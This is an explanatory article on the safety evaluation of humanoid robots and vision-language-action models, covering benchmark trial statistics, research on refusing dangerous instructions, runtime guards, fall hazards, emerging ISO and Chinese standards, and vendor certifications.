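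When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further than LIBERO does, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time on one group of tasks, and the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts. *RageVLA* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.65 on their test, against at most 0.25 for the earlier models with a full set of results. The RageVLA model receives an explicit list of the objects it detects and their positions. It still scored 0.965 in LIBERO's original layouts with that list removed, so the standard test could not have shown whether the model used it.

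### What 50 trials can show

LIBERO's usual protocol calls for 50 attempts per task. On real robots, researchers typically make fewer than 15, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). *X2Real* (2026) explains that a person often has to arrange the scene, reset it after each attempt, watch for danger and judge the result. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads this work over a network of evaluators, who compare models in pairs.

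Suppose a humanoid clears a table in 50 out of 50 trials. By the zero-failure rule used for driverless cars, its maker can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 6 per cent of the time. At that limit, a family that eats three meals a day at home would see a failure about every six days. If the robot succeeds in 45 of the 50 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 78 to 97 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each model.

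Fifty trials are enough to show that a robot can do a task, and to expose a collapse in performance like π0's when the camera moved, but they provide very little evidence about injuries. A trial usually counts as a success if the table ends up clear, even if the robot swung a knife over a child's hand. Dangerous objects may also be rare in the test. If a knife was on the table in only 5 of the 50 trials and the robot handled it safely each time, it could still mishandle knives up to 45 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. And if all 50 trials used the same table and lamp, the result applies only to that setup.

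Arriaga and colleagues argue that success rates alone can never establish reliability, and that a robot must also be able to estimate its own uncertainty. A robot that stops and asks when its uncertainty is high would be safer, but its maker would still have to test whether it stops at the right moments, which again takes many trials.

### Safe and unsafe versions of the same movement

To test whether models avoid following dangerous instructions, Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. A model that succeeds at the safe task has the skill to do the dangerous one, so not doing the dangerous one can be attributed to caution rather than lack of skill.

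They trained four models on the safe tasks only. In simulation, the models got better at the dangerous tasks as they improved at the safe ones. The researchers then ran π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials per condition and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. It completed 89 per cent of the safe handovers to the mannequin and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones. It carried out 42 per cent of instructions to throw away rubbish and 41 per cent of instructions to throw away valuables. Across five types of task, it completed an average of 46.0 per cent of safe instructions and 39.6 per cent of dangerous ones.

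This is unsurprising in one respect, since the training contained no examples of refusing. But the vision-language models that VLAs are built on contain some information about danger. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses this information or leaves it unused.

A low completion rate can also make a model look more cautious than it is. In simulation, π0 completed 33 per cent of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before irreversible harm in 61 per cent. When it got that far but did not finish, it may have dropped the object, which an assessor who counted only completed tasks would mistake for caution.

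Chen and colleagues added refusal examples to the training data, in which the arm begins to approach and then returns to a safe position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, or 2 in 500 trials, and success on safe tasks stayed about the same. This is the study's most encouraging result, but finding no dangerous handovers in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. The refusal examples were also built from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how the arm would handle a different kind of case, such as the candle under the lampshade. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look or sound alike.

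The other remedy tested was a runtime guard, a second learned model that used the images and the instruction to classify the task as safe or dangerous. It caught every electrical and fire hazard and 93 per cent of the hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. The guard checked the scene at the start and then about every 20 steps. At two steps a second, that would leave about ten seconds between checks, enough time for a child to reach the table. A guard that misses 7 in 100 hazards to people is useful as an extra layer of protection, but no assessor could accept it as the only one.

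### A robot that falls without power

A two-legged humanoid falls when its power is cut, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance, whereas a factory arm stops.

The fall alone can injure someone. If a robot 1.7 m tall tips over like a stiff rod from a lean of 5 degrees, its head hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds at roughly 7 m/s (25 km/h). An unpowered robot's knees would probably buckle and soften the fall, but the robot may weigh as much as an adult, and it can hit anyone closer to it than its own height. A guard that cut the power whenever a child came that close would drop the robot on the child, perhaps along with the pan.

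The alternative is to stop with the power on. Machinery standards allow such stops, but on a humanoid the balance software, motion sensors, leg motors and battery all become part of the safety function. They need a proven failure rate, like the relay on the factory arm. If the balance controller is itself a neural network, the assessor faces the same difficulty as with a learned people detector. The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but that too takes power and a second or two of correct control. Some makers avoid the problem by putting the robot's upper body on a wide wheeled base, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

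### Standards for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers this kind of fall in industrial settings. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told the outlet that publication was planned for about May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. ISO's project page, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, lists it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft still has to pass an ISO-wide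 round of comments and votes and then a final approval, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting.

The draft covers industrial mobile robots of any shape, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it leaves out homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The published scope doesn't mention learned models, although Franklin said that a separate ISO group had begun work on data sets for humanoids.

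The relevant standard for homes is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. ISO circulated a revision, *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), for comment that year but had not published it by spring 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a September guide for manufacturers examined five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. The EU's Machinery Regulation will nevertheless apply to these robots from January 2027.

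At the end of February 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry presented the country's first national system of standards for humanoids and "embodied" AI. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, describes six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 institutions contributed. The standards will have many products to cover, since more than 140 Chinese makers presented over 330 humanoid models in 2025. Unlike the published scope of ISO 25785-1, the Chinese system explicitly covers how developers handle data and train and deploy models. It is a framework for many separate standards, so its value to an assessor will depend on whether those standards contain tests and pass marks.

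### Certificates held by humanoids

Several humanoids already have certificates, which their makers advertise. Hu (2026) reports in *国产机器人拿到全球 “安全通行证”，可直接落地欧美工厂* that the G2 from the Chinese company AGIBOT received China's voluntary CR certificate for robots, along with European and American market certificates. The assessors checked whether the robot could give electric shocks or trap a hand, whether its control functions were safe, and whether hackers could break in. According to Hu, AGIBOT's A2 was the first humanoid with certificates from all three regions.

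China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that AGIBOT's A3 Ultra received certificates for radio equipment and for electrical, mechanical and functional safety. A second maker, AiMOGA, says in a press release carried in *Pertama di Dunia, Robot Humanoid Mornine Kantongi 3 Sertifikasi Standar Uni Eropa* that its Mornine is the first humanoid in the world with all three European certifications for machinery safety, radio equipment, and cybersecurity with data protection. The machinery certificate refers to the directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces in January.

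These certificates have value, because a humanoid can electrocute someone or crush a finger like any other machine. But none of the announcements describes a test of how the robot chooses its actions, or gives an integrity level, a list of approved tasks or a rate of dangerous errors. An assessor can certify an emergency stop and the circuits behind it without giving the robot an instruction. The four certificates that TÜV Rheinland's *TÜV莱茵为银河通用机器人颁发四项管理体系认证证书* (2026) announces for the humanoid maker Galbot cover the company's management systems, not its robots.

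### From the factory to the home

Until better evidence exists, makers can protect people in several conventional ways. The simplest is a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when somebody enters. The fence also keeps people out of the way if the robot falls. But a fenced humanoid gives up the main advantage of its shape, which is that it can work where people work.

Another option is a distance-based runtime guard like the warehouse robot's. Mantis Robotics, whose certified arm uses such a system, markets its detection technology for robots "in any form", including humanoids. Makers can also limit speed and force. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and about 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s. Such limits make a bump much less harmful, but they don't address the danger from a fall or a hot pan.

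With teleoperation, a person who can recognise a knife and a child steers the robot from a distance. But the robot needs a safe response when the connection drops, and the maker has to pay an operator. Having too few operators for the number of robots would bring back the inattention that contributed to the crash in Tempe.

Makers argue that limited use will produce the evidence that laboratories can't. Hu reports that the G2 has worked in electronics and car-parts factories since its launch in October 2025, checking tablets and sorting components, and presents this experience as the basis for its certificates. A maker running 500 robots for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would accumulate 2.4 million hours in a year. If nobody were seriously hurt in that time, the maker could claim with 95 per cent confidence that serious injuries occur less than about 1.25 times per million hours, which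 trials of 50 could not show.

The argument is sound for factories if people are near the robots during those hours. Hours behind a fence show that the robot can do its job and how often it falls, but not how often it would injure a passer-by. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, or by about April 2028, around when ISO 25785-1 is due.

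Evidence from factories also transfers poorly to homes. Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that homes contain children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. He estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting failures and learning from them. Cass has a commercial interest in the problem because iMerit supplies training data. But camera angles and object positions do vary between homes, and changing them reduced success in the altered versions of LIBERO.

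A maker could begin with a short list of household tasks, such as folding laundry and putting away plates, and make the robot decline everything else. Engineers could then analyse the hazards of each task, and an authority could lengthen the list through dynamic certification. This seems more promising than approving a robot for any instruction at once, though a robot with such limits sells less well. The list still doesn't restrict the people in the home, whereas a factory can train its workers and keep visitors out. A toddler, for example, may climb into the laundry basket.
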